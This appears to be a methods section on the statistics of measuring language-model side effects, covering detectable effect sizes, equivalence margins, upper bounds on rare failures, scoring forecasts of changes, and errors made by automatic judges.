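Testing many behaviours produces false alarms. If an intervention leaves 66 behaviours unaffected and researchers test each at the 5% level, about 3.3 will look affected by chance (66 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 97%. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which reduces false alarms but, because it sets a stricter threshold, also misses more real effects.

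A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed, so researchers should report the smallest effect their test could reliably detect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates this as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level. When two versions of a model answer the same n questions, the standard error is about √(d/n), where d is the share of questions that only one version gets right.

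GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and d was typically 7.7% in Singh's comparisons of compressed models with their originals, so the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × √(0.077 / 1,319), or about 2.1 percentage points. Pinpoint tuning changed GSM8K scores by −1.22 points in one Llama-2 model and +1.59 in another. Both changes are below that threshold, so they could be due to chance, but the true effects could also be somewhat larger. In the forecasting study, the smallest detectable side effect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on the judge's four-point scale.

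Researchers need an equivalence test to show that an ability survived. They first declare a margin, the largest change they would accept, and then check that the 90% confidence interval for the measured change lies entirely within it. If the margin is two points and the measured change is −0.5, a standard error of 0.8 gives an interval from −1.8 to +0.8, and the model passes. A standard error of 1.5 gives an interval from −3.0 to +2.0, and the model fails, although an ordinary significance test would find no significant change in either case.

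For an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, the number of questions needed is

n = (2.93)² × d / margin²

On MMLU, where Singh found a typical d of 14%, this means about 3,000 questions for a margin of two points and 12,000 for one point. Singh's figures are lower, at 2,164 and 8,656, because Singh uses 2.49 instead of 2.93, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing. Singh also looked at 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with a margin set in advance. Margins should also depend on the behaviour, because two more harmful answers per hundred requests might matter even if two points on MMLU may not.

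A model's score can stay the same even when its individual answers change. Across 1,707 comparisons, Singh found that the share of questions whose result changed was typically about five times the change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the models got different questions right. Researchers should publish the change in accuracy and the share of questions whose result changed, along with the individual answers.

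### Rare failures

When a test finds no failures, the true rate could still be above zero. At the 95% level, the upper limit after n trials is

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 300 trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Common statistical software can give a misleading result when the sample contains no failures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, then gives an interval from zero to zero. These limits assume independent trials, so 300 answers to the same ten prompts provide weaker evidence about other prompts than answers to 300 different prompts.

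Changes in rare failures are especially hard to measure. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. Together, 2,000 answers from the original model and 2,000 from the fine-tuned one typically contained no failures, so they couldn't show whether training had helped. Direct testing took a few hundred thousand answers.

An alternative method, ALE, exaggerates the difference between the two models' token probabilities, moving away from the fine-tuned model until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back to estimate the fine-tuned model's rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires full access to both models, and it can't discover unexpected side effects because someone has to specify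 the failure first.

### Scoring forecasts

To measure predictability, researchers should record a forecast for every version of the model and every behaviour before intervening. They can publish the forecasts, or a digital fingerprint of the file, so that nobody can revise them later. They should then score sign, rank and size separately, because a forecast can do well on one and badly on another. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

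| Behaviour | Forecast change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −4 | −8 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | +1 | −1 |
| Mathematics | +2 | +2 |
| Stated confidence | +4 | +6 |

The forecast puts the four changes in the right order, so the rank correlation is 1. It gets three of the four signs right, but the one it gets wrong matters most for safety. Its average absolute error is 2 points, compared with 4.25 for a forecast of no change.

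Each score needs a simple baseline. For the direction of a change, the baseline is to always guess the more common direction. For size, another baseline worth trying is each behaviour's average change under earlier interventions. This average beat the propagation forecast at finding the largest side effects of steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* relies on ranks because the order of effects was more repeatable than their sizes, but a developer deciding whether to deploy a model needs the sizes too.

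Forecasts of rare failures should be probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) recommends proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe.

When localized interventions and whole-model fine-tuning are equally effective, the side effects of localized interventions are easier to predict if forecasts of them beat their baselines by a wider margin than forecasts for fine-tuning do. Researchers should also repeat the measurements for each version, because noise makes small side effects look less predictable than they are.

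### Judges and cost

Most tests of behaviour use another model to grade the answers, and grading errors can be larger than the side effects. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to score at least 0.80 on a measure of agreement with human raters, but it scored 0.56. In the forecasting study, two model judges agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but human ratings matched the main judge's on only a few behaviours. Two judges can make the same mistakes, so comparing them with each other can't replace comparing them with human raters.

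Simple grading rules can also give wrong results. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching for the correct answer in the text underestimated how often models gave in by 18 to 24 points, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars". Their first judged run showed 100% initial accuracy because the software found the word "correct" inside "incorrect". Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers, and one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical text. Researchers should save every response so they can regrade all versions with the same judge.

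Errors by the judge also make it harder to rule out rare failures. If a judge misses a fifth of real failures and finds none in 300 answers, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.25% instead of 1%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report about three failures in 300 even when there are none.

The full design requires 270 changed models (six versions at five strengths, with three seeds and three base models), before adding the extra random sets. Collecting 3,000 answers from each to put an upper limit on the rate of a single rare failure would take 810,000 answers, over six times as many as the forecasting study generated per model. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem of scale in SteerScope and ran their more demanding tests on 50 of 500 concepts, and full fine-tuning on only 20.

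A less demanding approach is to screen many behaviours with small tests, then run large tests on the behaviours that changed and on the most serious failures. The second round needs new prompts because the most striking results of a small test are often partly due to chance. In Aamir and Bin Adil's pilot, Qwen sometimes dropped a correct answer without giving another, and all five cases came after the user said that everyone else disagreed. The pattern was statistically significant and had a plausible explanation, but in the full experiment only two of nine such cases followed that kind of challenge.
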